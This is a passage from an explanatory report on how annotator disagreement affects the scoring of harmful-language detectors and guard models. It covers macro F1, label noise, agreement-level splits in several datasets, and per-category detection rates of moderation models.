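| Always "threat" | 0.95 | 0.973 | 0.800 | 0.89 |

All three detectors match 200 of the 210 gold labels. The first uses the label "threat" 10 times, always correctly, but misses half of the 20 gold threats, so its F1 for threats is 2 × 10 ÷ (10 + 20) = 0.67. The third uses the label 30 times and is right 20 times, so its F1 is 2 × 20 ÷ (30 + 20) = 0.80.

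Each disputed post that a detector moves from "insult" to "threat" has an even chance of being a gold threat. By the threshold rule of Lipton and colleagues, the move raises the expected F1 for threats whenever that F1 is below 1. On average, it also lowers the numerator and denominator of the insult F1 by 1 each, but these are so large (380 ÷ 390 for the first detector) that the score barely changes. Macro F1 gives the two subcategories equal weight, so the small loss on insults offsets little of the gain on threats.

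The gap between the first and third detectors is 0.07, about six times the gap between first and second place on the subcategories in the 2023 sexism contest. Macro recall would widen it, with scores of 0.75, 0.86 and 0.97 for the three detectors. Moderators may have good reasons to prefer the third detector, for instance if they would rather check a few extra insults than miss a threat. But that is a policy decision, and people who rank detectors by macro F1 make it without having to defend it.

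The ranking also depends on chance. If the coin flips for the disputed posts had come out as 13 insults and 7 threats, the detector that always answers "insult" would have scored 0.86 and the one that always answers "threat" 0.84. Twenty fair coin flips produce seven or fewer threats 13 percent of the time.

Similar reversals happen with ordinary labelling mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) simulated image test sets with a growing share of mislabelled pictures and found points at which two models swapped ranks. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) compared seven ways of combining crowdworkers' votes into one label. Better combined labels gave better predictions of the classifiers' true scores and ranks.

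### Dropping the disputed posts

In both examples, disputed posts lower the score of a detector that makes no avoidable mistakes. One remedy is to test only on posts where the annotators agreed, as Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) argue in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*. In their model, annotators always agree on easy items and flip coins on hard ones. They say hard items are worth studying but don't allow a fair comparison of two systems, because nobody can yet determine the correct label.

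Annotators can also agree on hard items by chance, though. Suppose that two annotators choose between two equally common labels for 1,000 items and disagree on 100, which gives a kappa of 0.8. If they guess at random on hard items, their guesses match half the time, so the 100 disagreements imply roughly 100 more hard items among the 900 agreements. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that this number could be as high as 125 at 95 percent confidence, and that two equally good systems might then differ by up to 35 correct answers by luck. If five annotators agreed unanimously on 660 of 1,000 items, those 660 would be a cleaner set, with at most 5 percent noise, even though the annotators' kappa would probably be only about 0.64.

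Removing disputed posts can also inflate a weak detector's score. In the set of 100 threats and 100 insults, suppose an expert correctly labeled the 80 disputed posts. One detector gets half of them right and another gets 72 right, and both get all the clear posts right. Their macro F1 scores are 0.80 and 0.96 on the full set, but both score 1.00 on the 120 clear posts, so removing the disputed posts hides the difference between the detectors.

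This is a serious problem for harmful language, because annotators disagree most about the subtler kinds of harm. If the sexism contest's organisers had kept only the test posts with a unanimous subcategory, they would have had about 171 posts and no examples of threats of harm, backhanded compliments or condescending advice. Macro F1 would then have averaged at most eight subcategories instead of 11.

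### Does agreement between people cap a detector's score?

Many researchers treat agreement between annotators as the highest score a detector can reach. *Rule Writing or Annotation*, a study of software that finds noun phrases, scored its annotators against the reference labels and called the results an effective upper bound for any system trained on those annotators' work. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* was that agreement approximates an upper bound for classifiers. On this view, a detector that matched human agreement on subcategories would have nothing left to learn from the dataset.

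Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, searched for the origin of the idea that agreement between annotators limits how well a system can score. With a professional literature search service, they found many papers that stated the idea, some by prominent researchers, but none that cited a source for it. They also found six papers describing 20 systems that scored higher than the annotators had agreed with one another. Across the 20 systems, the median agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.84.

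Some comparisons of this kind mix two scales. Kappa subtracts chance agreement and F1 doesn't, so the same annotations can get very different scores. In *Assigning factuality values to semantic relations extracted from biomedical research literature*, annotators had a kappa of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.91. A system with an F1 of 0.85 would score above the annotators' kappa but below their F1. But the finding holds when the measures are similar. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) had people label the parts of speech in 300 sentences from scratch, and their agreement was lower than the 97 percent accuracy that software had achieved for more than a decade.

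A detector can do better than this supposed limit. If 70 percent of annotators would call a post a threat and 30 percent an insult, two annotators chosen at random agree with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A detector that always answers "threat" agrees with a random annotator 70 percent of the time. If the gold label is the majority vote of three annotators, the detector matches it 78 percent of the time.

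The table applies this to the 200 invented posts. The 120 clear posts stay the same. Half of the 80 disputed posts lean towards "threat" and half towards "insult", by an amount that varies by row. The detector always gives the more popular answer, except in the first row, where neither answer is more popular. Because the two subcategories are balanced, accuracy and macro F1 are the same here.

| Split among annotators on disputed posts | Two annotators with each other | Detector against one annotator | Detector against a majority of three |
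|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 70 to 30 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Agreement is a true ceiling only in the first row, where opinion is evenly divided.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to compare a model with annotators on the same metric, F1. Each item was a random number, and the higher the number, the more likely a simulated annotator was to label it "yes". Two annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A simple statistical model was then trained on the training labels. Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. The model scored higher because it always gave the more likely label, while the annotators' labels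 varied at random.

A second round of simulations gave the annotators different thresholds for "yes", made them more consistent, hid from the model some of the information the annotators used, or made the model's answers random too. The model won in 46 of the 54 combinations. It did especially well when the annotators' thresholds were far apart, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other. Six of its eight losses came when the annotators relied most on information it lacked. A harmful-language detector has the same disadvantage if it sees only a comment and the annotators could read the whole thread.

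These simulations are very simple, as Richie and colleagues admit, and cover only yes/no labels, but they are enough to refute a universal limit. Agreement still predicts a model's score to some extent. The correlation between the two was 0.48 in the first simulation and 0.51 across all the systems that Boguslav and Cohen collected, including those that did worse than people.

Agreement does limit how often the annotators themselves can be right. Two annotators who both choose the correct label must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both correct. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derive from this that the average annotator's accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement, provided that one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. With many annotators and an average raw agreement of 0.64, the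 average annotator is right at most 80 percent of the time.

They also prove that a model's accuracy against the gold labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy, assuming that where the gold label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to choose the correct label as any particular wrong one. By comparing the two bounds, they conclude that the best model had overtaken the average annotator at sorting film reviews into positive and negative (0.971 against a human limit of 0.939). With five grades of sentiment, the model scored 0.591 against a human limit of 0.660, so they could not conclude the same. Both bounds also assume that each item has one true label, which is doubtful when annotators disagree because they hold different views of what counts as a threat.

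### F1 between two annotators as a reference point

Although human agreement isn't a ceiling, it helps to know how well a second person would have scored. Hripcsak and Rothschild showed in 2005 that F1 can serve as a measure of agreement between two raters, and Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, works through their idea. For one class,

F1 between raters = 2a ÷ (2a + b + c)

where a is the number of items that both raters put in the class, and b and c are the numbers that only the first or only the second put there. In Evans's example, the counts are 227, 31 and 50, so F1 is 454 ÷ 535 = 0.85. Kappa also needs the number of items that neither rater chose. With 192 of those it is 0.68, and it climbs towards 0.85 as that number grows. For a rare subcategory in a large sample, the two measures therefore tend to be close.

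*Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* explains the same formula as the share of all positive findings, by either rater, that the other rater confirmed. In the East Asian prejudice data, the two annotators' F1 for threats was 0.44, so 44 percent of the threat labels from either annotator were confirmed by the other. At least for a single class, this partly answers Powers's complaint that F1 has no clear meaning.

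To get a human reference for macro F1, a team can calculate one annotator's F1 against the other's labels for each subcategory and average the results. *DiMB-RE*, a collection of labelled papers on diet and gut bacteria, also scores one annotator against the other but does not average over classes. The human and machine scores are comparable only if they cover the same posts and classes.

How a detector compares with a human annotator also depends on whether that annotator helped choose the gold label. On a post that splits opinion 70 to 30, an annotator who was one of three voters matches the majority 79 percent of the time, because their own vote counts towards it. A fourth annotator, who didn't vote, matches it only 61 percent of the time. The best possible detector matches it 78 percent of the time, so it seems no better than the voter but far better than the outsider. The outsider is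 the fairer comparison, since the detector didn't vote either.

Suppose a detector has an F1 of 0.40 for threats. If the F1 between annotators is 0.85, people can apply the definition consistently, so the problem is probably the detector or a very small sample. If the F1 between annotators is 0.44, the definition and the labels may also be at fault. The detector could still be making worse mistakes than the annotators, by missing explicit threats and matching the labels on doubtful ones by chance. Checking this requires separate scores for agreed and disputed posts.

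### When disputes follow a pattern

Most of these calculations assume that disputes are random. Annotators often disagree, or agree, for reasons that a detector can learn.

Suppose the annotators of the first invented test set labelled every disputed post with a swear word as an insult and every other disputed post as a threat. The guidelines don't mention swearing, and a careful reading of them would put half of these posts in the other subcategory. A detector that has learned the annotators' habit from the training data matches all 80 disputed gold labels and scores 1.00, although by the guidelines it is right about only 160 of the 200 posts. A detector that follows the guidelines scores 0.80. Shared habits therefore give the worse detector the higher score, and they break the rule that a score against imperfect labels underestimates true accuracy.

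Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, simulated random and systematic annotation errors. They created 3,000 items with known true labels from five classes, then corrupted the labels to imitate a human annotator. They trained a neural network on 2,000 corrupted items and scored it on the other 1,000, first against the corrupted labels, as is usual, and then against the true ones. When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the true labels because it had ignored the noise. When the simulated annotator overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too. At low enough levels of agreement, scoring against the corrupted labels then overstated the network's performance.

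In Reidsma and Carletta's simulations, the level of agreement below which scores were inflated depended on how strongly the input predicted the true label. With a very strong relationship, inflation began below a kappa of about 0.55. With a moderate or strong one, it occurred at levels of agreement that researchers usually accept, and with a weak one it could occur even above 0.8. Subtle subcategories presumably resemble the weak case, since it is hard to tell from a post's wording which of two neighbouring labels is right. Macro F1 is also most sensitive to habits like overusing a rare label, although Reidsma and Carletta measured only accuracy.

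The sexism data allows a rough test of whether the disputed labels were random. Experts had to settle 15 of the 18 backhanded compliments. If they had chosen at random among three labels, a detector would match no more than about a third of those 15 on average. Alajmi and Pergola's debate system found all 18. Unless the labels had leaked into its training data, the experts' choices weren't random, and random labels alone can't explain a low score on that subcategory.

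*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) proposes simulating the highest score that a given level of agreement can support. If a classifier beats a reasonable model of a human, it may be learning noise in the dataset. The simulated maximum depends on how the simulated people make mistakes. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether language models can stand in for annotators, varies this. In some of its simulations, each annotator favours particular labels when making an error, and in others, half of all errors are the same wrong label.

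To find patterns in disagreement, Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two annotators disagreed and checking whether one annotator's label predicts the other's. For sibling subcategories, this test will nearly always find a link, because most disputes about threats involve insults. A better check is whether the disputes run mainly in one direction. If annotator A chose "threat" and annotator B chose "insult" 30 times, and the reverse happened only five times, the two are applying different thresholds, and a detector can learn whichever threshold dominates the gold labels.

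Neither check can find a habit that all the annotators share, because a shared habit causes no disagreement. To find one, a team needs people from outside the original group to relabel a sample of the posts the annotators agreed on, without seeing the existing labels.

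## Experiments that score detectors on agreed and disputed items

Few real test sets come with true labels, but some keep every annotator's vote. Researchers can then score a detector separately on posts where the annotators agreed and posts where they disagreed, or score the same predictions against several versions of the labels. Most of these experiments use only two or three labels, and several report accuracy or the F1 of a single class instead of macro F1.

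### Hateful or only offensive

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, from June 2026, uses HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. The workers disagreed on 48.7 percent of the training posts and on 950 of the roughly 1,900 test posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 68 percent of the posts whose majority label was offensive, 51 percent of the hateful ones and 36 percent of the normal ones.

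On 405 of the 950 disputed test posts (42.6 percent), annotators voted only for hateful or offensive, so they agreed that the post was harmful and differed only on the kind of harm. The other 57 percent had at least one vote for normal. The abstract gives 42.6 percent as a share of all disagreement in HateXplain, but the count covers only test posts.

The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from Google. The first learned from majority labels and the second from soft labels, which give the share of annotators who chose each class. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged those outputs to get its answer.

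| Accuracy on test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.688 |
| Agreed | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Disputed | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| Disputed between hateful and offensive only | 0.595 | 0.605 | 0.553 |
| Disputed, gold label hateful | 0.743 | 0.730 | 0.760 |
| Disputed, gold label offensive | 0.454 | 0.462 | 0.245 |
| Disputed, gold label normal (calculated from the other rows) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

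Overall accuracy was 0.69, but it was 0.80 on agreed posts and 0.58 on disputed ones. Soft labels did not change this 22-point gap, and the model with one output per annotator widened it to 28 points. All three models did slightly better on posts where annotators disagreed about the kind of harm, hateful or offensive, than on disputed posts in general.

These figures are accuracies, and macro F1 can't be calculated from them because the paper doesn't report precision for each class. However, the third model recognised only 24.5 percent of the disputed offensive posts, so its F1 for that class on disputed posts is at most 0.39, even with perfect precision. This had little effect on overall accuracy because the same model did better on disputed posts labelled normal. "Offensive" is the middle category, and it may rarely get the highest score when outputs that favour "hateful" are averaged with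 others that favour "normal".

On the posts in the hateful/offensive group that each model got wrong, the first model's average confidence was 0.71 and the third's was 0.50. The researchers count this as the third model's one real gain, since a platform could send low-confidence posts to a person. But they reported confidence only for these errors. If the third model is less confident on all posts, its confidence scores won't help a platform find the doubtful ones.

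The first model gave the outvoted annotator's label on 29 percent of the disputed posts. The researchers write that about 70 percent of its answers on these posts matched the majority, but they report an accuracy of 58 percent. If the 29 and 58 percent figures are both right, about 13 percent of the answers were labels that none of the three annotators had chosen, and these answers are the most likely to be real mistakes.

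With three votes per post, nobody can tell whether a 2–1 split comes from a different view or from one person misreading. To investigate, the researchers compared the words that annotators had marked as reasons for their labels. In the hateful/offensive group, 58 percent of the pairs who chose different labels had an overlap of at least half in the words they marked, and some had marked exactly the same words. This counts against careless reading, although a worker can mark the right slur and still choose the wrong label by mistake.

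### How much of the gap is built in

Sorting posts by annotator agreement produces a gap in accuracy even for a detector that can't be improved. Suppose that, for each of 1,000 posts, 70 percent of people would call it hateful and 30 percent would call it offensive, and that a detector always answers "hateful". If three annotators label each post, they will be unanimous on about 370 posts and split on about 630. The detector will match the majority on about 93 percent of the unanimous posts and 70 percent of the split ones.

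Every post in this example is equally disputable, and the detector always gives the most popular answer. The 23-point gap appears only because the same votes sort the posts and set the gold labels. Real datasets contain many posts that everyone finds clear, which would widen the best detector's gap. The 22-point gap in HateXplain is therefore not evidence of a fault in the models.

An annotator who hadn't voted on the gold labels would be a fairer standard for the models. The researchers didn't ask a fourth person to label the disputed posts, so they can't show whether the models did worse than another reader would have.

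### Five votes per tweet

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) had five crowdworkers label each of 10,753 tweets about COVID-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter as offensive or not. They hid a tweet with a known answer in every batch of five and dropped workers who got fewer than 70 percent of these right. Five votes allow three levels of agreement: unanimous, 4–1 and 3–2. For the experiments, they balanced offensive and inoffensive tweets at each level, so the class mix can't explain the differences between levels.

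| BERT trained on | F1, unanimous tweets | F1, 4–1 tweets | F1, 3–2 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 unanimous and 4–1 tweets | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 |
| 900 unanimous tweets | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| 900 tweets split 3–2 | 0.662 | 0.639 | 0.567 |

Part of the steep fall from 0.86 to 0.57 is unavoidable. When a single annotator's vote sets the gold label and opinion is divided 60 to 40, a detector that always gives the more popular answer matches the label only 60 percent of the time. On a balanced set, an F1 of 0.57 could be close to the best possible score.

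Training the model on disputed tweets didn't improve its score on them. It scored 0.567, against 0.574 for the model trained only on the clearer ones. Adding the 3–2 tweets to the other 1,800 slightly lowered the average score across all test tweets, from 0.755 to 0.745.

The disputed labels still carried information. Leonardelli and colleagues replaced the gold labels of the 3–2 training tweets with random ones and retrained the model. Its F1 fell from 0.639 to 0.505, about what random guessing would score on two balanced classes. A 3–2 vote is therefore a noisy signal of how people read a tweet. The coin-flip model of disputed items explains why random labels lower scores, but it is too pessimistic for these tweets. The researchers conclude that teams shouldn't settle hard cases by chance or throw them away.

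They also rescored 81 systems from OffensEval 2020, a SemEval task on offensive tweets in which most systems had an F1 above 0.90. Five new annotators labelled each of 1,173 test tweets, and the researchers calculated the systems' average F1 at each level of agreement.

| Agreement among new annotators | Tweets | Average F1 of 81 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 887 | 0.915 |
| 4–1 | 173 | 0.817 |
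| 3–2 | 113 | 0.656 |

Annotators were unanimous on three quarters of the tweets, which largely explains the high scores. Leonardelli and colleagues want test sets to contain more disputed posts. But they estimated that annotators would be unanimous on 69 percent of the 400,000 tweets first collected, so the contest's mix was close to the mix on a real platform. Adding disputed posts would make the test harder and less like ordinary traffic, and the added labels would be the least reliable. Publishing a score for each level of agreement avoids choosing a mix.

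### The share of harmful posts changes with agreement

Comparing scores on agreed and disputed items can mislead if the classes aren't balanced. *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on the same tweets without training them on the dataset, and kept the natural class mix. The F1 scores here are for the offensive class only.

| | Unanimous | 4–1 | 3–2 |
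|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with gold label offensive | 19% | 35% | 45% |
| F1 from flagging every tweet | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, accuracy | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, F1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5, accuracy | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5, F1 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

GPT-3.5's F1 did not fall as annotators disagreed more, but its accuracy fell by 25 points. GPT-3.5 flags a great many tweets, which gives a higher F1 when offensive tweets are more common. On the most disputed tweets, where annotators split 3–2, its F1 was higher than that of the newer GPT-4o, which had the lowest F1 of all 12 models but the second-highest accuracy. A program that flagged every one of those tweets would have had an F1 of 0.62, about the same as the average model.

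Larger models helped mainly on tweets that annotators agreed about. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had an F1 10.6 points higher than the 8-billion version on unanimous tweets, but only 3.1 points higher on tweets where annotators split 3–2. The models also flagged disputed tweets as offensive too readily. Where three of five annotators had found a tweet inoffensive, the models agreed with that majority only 46 percent of the time. Lu and colleagues also ran each tweet at five settings of randomness and found that each model's answers were consistent even on the most disputed tweets, with a kappa above 0.75.

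Other tests of language models found the same drop. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) reports it for several models on Leonardelli's tweets. In *Comparing LLM Text Annotation Skills* (2025), which used posts about human rights violations, the precision of GPT-4 and Llama 3 dropped sharply on the posts that had needed an adjudicator.

Macro F1 can be distorted in the same way. Yin, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *AnnoBERT*, describe a detector that learns from both the text and each annotator's labelling history. They compared it with plain BERT on Reddit posts labelled for misogyny. Of the 1,231 test posts, 170 were disputed, and 102 of those were misogynistic. None of the 1,061 agreed posts were misogynistic, so the researchers scored only the whole test set and the disputed posts. The class scores below are approximate, calculated from the recall they report for each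 class.

| | BERT | AnnoBERT |
|---|---|---|
| All posts: F1, misogynistic | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| All posts: F1, harmless | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| All posts: macro F1 as reported | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Disputed posts: F1, misogynistic | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Disputed posts: F1, harmless | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Disputed posts: macro F1 as reported | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Both detectors have a lower macro F1 on the disputed posts alone, but a higher F1 for misogyny. All the misogynistic posts are disputed, so each detector finds the same ones whether or not the agreed posts are included. Leaving out the agreed posts removes some false alarms, which raises the F1 for misogyny. It also removes about 1,000 easy harmless posts, so the missed misogyny lowers the F1 for harmless text far more. The fall in macro F1 from 0.66 to 0.53 therefore comes from the change in prevalence.

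Yin and colleagues emphasise that AnnoBERT's lead grows from 3 points overall to 5 on disputed posts, but the same shift in prevalence would enlarge any gain in finding misogyny. The larger lead is also uncertain, because the disputed set is small and the standard errors over ten training runs are 2.7 points for BERT and 1.2 for AnnoBERT. The test suits AnnoBERT too, since it predicts the label that a known group of annotators would give. A platform has no such group for a new post.

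### Similar macro F1, opposite errors

The newest of these experiments, *What Majority Labels Hide*, records which way the votes leaned. Three native speakers labelled each of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic as sexist or not, and disagreed on 34 percent. On the combined test set of 1,347 comments, GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro F1 of 0.80, and AraBERT, a small Arabic model trained on the dataset, had 0.77.

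GPT-5.6 Terra and the trained models were wrong on 30 to 45 percent of the disputed comments and 9 to 23 percent of the unanimous ones, depending on the model and dialect. An annotator picked at random from the three would differ from the majority on a third of the disputed comments, so a model that was wrong on 30 percent of them did about as well as a single annotator.

GPT-5.6 Terra and the trained models had close macro F1 scores but made opposite kinds of errors. GPT-5.6 Terra did worst on comments that only one of the three annotators had called sexist, labelling 51 to 59 percent of them sexist. The trained models did worst on comments that two annotators had called sexist, missing 31 to 56 percent of them. They also missed 12 to 26 percent of the comments that all three annotators had called sexist, while GPT-5.6 Terra missed 3 to 11 percent.

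One of the researchers read 245 of the errors. GPT-5.6 Terra had flagged 35 comments that gave religious advice on modesty, which the majority had labelled not sexist. All three annotators had agreed on 23 of them, so by the annotators' standard those are plain errors. Another group of errors contained 19 comments that made insulting generalisations about women, although the majority label was "not sexist". For 14 of these, one annotator had chosen "sexist". A detector that flags those 14 matches that annotator's label, but macro F1 counts both kinds of error equally.

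The researchers also used the votes to test whether disputes explain low scores. Most models did worst on Egyptian comments. The researchers calculated each model's error rate for comments with zero, one, two and three votes for sexist, then applied those rates to the mix of votes in the Egyptian set. The mix could explain a shortfall in macro F1 of at most 0.027. The actual shortfall was 0.073 for GPT-5.6 Terra and between 0.092 and 0.166 for four Arabic language models. Disputed comments were also rarer in the Egyptian set than in the other two, so they can't be the main reason for the low scores there.

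As in HateXplain, training on soft labels didn't clearly change the main score. It moved the models' predicted shares closer to the annotators' votes on disputed comments and further from them on unanimous ones, a change that only soft scoring methods can measure.

### Scoring against individual annotators

All of these splits still treat the majority vote as correct on disputed posts. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, drop that assumption and ask how many individual annotators would agree with each of a detector's decisions. Counting the raw votes would be unfair to the detector, because some are slips. The researchers therefore try to recover each annotator's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same item again and again. For two labels, the method works like this:

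1. Find out how often annotators contradict themselves. In many datasets, some people unknowingly label the same item twice. If each answer is a slip with probability p, two answers differ with probability r = 2p(1 − p), because exactly one of them must be a slip. So p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) ÷ 2. The researchers calculate p separately for items with different levels of agreement.
2. Remove the expected slips from the votes. The corrected share for a label is (observed share − p) ÷ (1 − 2p), or zero if that is negative.
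3. Draw about ten labels for each item at random, using the corrected shares.
4. Compare the detector's one answer with all ten, using any measure.

In the researchers' example, six out of ten people call a comment toxic. Annotators of similar comments contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time, which implies that any one label has a 0.176 chance of being a slip. Correcting for slips raises the toxic share to (0.600 − 0.176) ÷ (1 − 0.352), or about 0.65. A detector that flags this comment therefore matches about 65 percent of the sampled labels.

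Gordon and colleagues applied the method to 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against toxic language. Four to ten people had rated each comment, and the data included about 100,000 repeated labels. The table compares a detector popular in Jigsaw's public contest with an imaginary perfect detector that always gives the majority label. ROC AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The F1 column is calculated from precision and recall.

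| | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall | F1, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real detector, majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 | 0.64 |
| Real detector, individuals' labels | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 | 0.51 |
| Perfect detector, majority labels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Perfect detector, individuals' labels | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 | 0.60 |

The paper's abstract describes a fall in ROC AUC from 0.95 to 0.73, but the first figure is the best published detector's score on majority labels and the second is a perfect detector's score on individuals' labels. The detector the researchers tested themselves fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

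Recall falls so far because many comments are toxic to a minority of readers, and each minority vote now counts as a toxic label that the detector missed. The researchers conclude that the usual scores greatly overstate how well such detectors serve people. That is a fair conclusion about how satisfied readers would be, but the detector looks better in the table than the size of the fall suggests. The perfect detector falls just as far, and the real one's F1 is now 0.10 behind it instead of 0.36. The remaining gap is mostly due to low precision, which the team can work on.

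Gordon and colleagues describe the perfect detector's scores as the highest any classifier could reach. This is true for accuracy, but the real detector already has slightly higher recall, and a higher F1 is also possible. The threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest reachable F1, so a detector should flag any comment that more than about 30 percent of people find toxic, whereas the perfect detector flags only those that a majority find toxic.

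The size of the correction depends on the estimated slip rate. Some datasets have no repeated labels, so the researchers also tried predicting each person's answers from those of similar annotators. On the Jigsaw data, this method raised the perfect detector's recall from 0.49 to 0.62, compared with 0.41 with no correction for slips. They checked the correction on 2,662 cases where someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, which shows that person's usual answer. It brought accuracy 27 percent closer to the value for those usual answers and ROC AUC 36 percent closer, so most of the discrepancy remained.

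The method also discards the votes of any minority smaller than the slip rate. If a small group of annotators consistently votes "threat" where others don't, the method may remove those votes as noise.

Disagreement lowered scores far less on tasks with clearer answers. A perfect classifier agreed with 99.7 percent of individual labels for the meaning of a word in a sentence, 91 percent for objects in small photographs, and 79.5 percent for web pages rated on a five-step scale of adult content.

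The formula extends to any number of classes, so a team could use it to rescore a subcategory macro F1. With more than two classes, it assumes that an annotator who slips is equally likely to choose any of the other labels. This is doubtful for subcategories of harm, since someone who misreads a threat will choose "insult" far more often than "condescending advice". Gordon and colleagues say that collecting more repeated labels would remove the need for this assumption.

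### What a low score on disputed posts can mean

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue that researchers too often assume a model is wrong when its answer differs from a human label. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies, none mainly about harmful language. The three researchers, 13 language models and 165 crowdworkers labelled the texts with the same instructions.

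Except for one older model, the language models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models disagreed with people, and with one another, mostly on the texts that had divided the researchers. Rewriting a vague set of instructions raised agreement among people and between people and models, so at least some of the original disagreement came from the instructions.

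This weakens the case that a low score on disputed items reflects a flaw in the detector, but doesn't rule it out. The same texts can be hard for both people and models even if they make different mistakes on them. They can also make the same mistake, and their agreement would then look like accuracy. Nakamura and colleagues compare annotators without knowing the right answers, so they can show that the models behave like careful readers but not that either group is correct.

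If detectors could recognise disputed posts, a platform could send them to a human reviewer instead of enforcing a majority label that three other annotators might have reversed. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, train a language model to give a label, a reason and a confidence score, and reward it when the confidence is close to the share of annotators who chose that label. On three two-class tasks, including offensive language detection, they report less overconfidence on borderline texts and no loss in classification performance.

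The Arabic study suggests that disputed comments are hard to pick out. Its models had to rank them above unanimous ones, and the best reached an ROC AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing. A simple method based on word frequencies reached about 0.60.

Besides scoring an outside annotator on the disputed posts, a team can count the detector's answers that match no annotator. For subcategories, reporting recall for each class at each level of agreement is safer than computing a separate macro F1 for each level, because the mix of classes changes between levels. Some classes may also be missing from a level. In the sexism contest, for example, the unanimous posts include no threats of harm.

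## Tests of guard models, category by category

The detectors in those experiments mostly chose between two or three labels. Guard models use from seven to more than 50 categories, but their makers usually publish one binary F1 per benchmark, which doesn't measure how well a model tells the categories apart.

### One F1 per benchmark

*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compares Roblox Guard, built by the gaming company Roblox, with six other models on 13 benchmarks. Each score is an F1 for deciding whether a text is harmful. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same format for a guard model aimed at finance, medicine and law. Both papers test the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3.

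| Benchmark | F1, Nandwana and colleagues | F1, Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.970 | – |
| XSTest | 0.883 | 0.884 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.794 | 0.791 |
| ExpGuardTest, prompts | – | 0.711 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 0.701 | 0.770 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.537 | 0.451 |
| ToxicChat | 0.509 | 0.537 |
| RobloxGuard-Eval | 0.035 | – |

The same model's F1 ranges from 0.035 to 0.970, partly because the benchmarks differ in make-up. SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 harmful prompts, so false alarms can't lower the score, and an F1 of 0.97 means the model caught about 94 of them. The two teams also got results 7 points apart on WildGuardTest and 9 points apart on SafeRLHF, presumably because they set up the model or sampled the data differently.

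Results for each category show which harms a model misses. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 24 guard models and general language models on 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 in each of 11 categories, and 300 harmless ones. The researchers left out borderline prompts, and two of the three approved every item. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that four of the systems flagged.

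| | Hate speech | Manipulation and fraud | Privacy | Cyber attacks | Cheating and spam | Self-harm | All 11 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 85 | 93 | 93 | 99 | 88 | 91 | 95 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 76 | 38 | 46 | 90 | 47 | 87 | 74 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 42 | 50 | 69 | 86 | 47 | 64 | 70 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 90 | 26 | 13 | 7 | 21 | 90 | 53 |

OpenAI's model and Llama Guard 4 performed similarly overall, but OpenAI's model caught far more hate speech, while Llama Guard 4 caught more privacy violations. With 100 prompts per category, a detection rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten points either way, so only the large gaps are good evidence of a real difference.

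Microsoft's Azure service did well on prompts that fit its four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). It flagged only 7 percent of the requests about cyber attacks because no category covers them. A developer who saw only the average of 53 percent might conclude that the service is bad at recognising harm in general.

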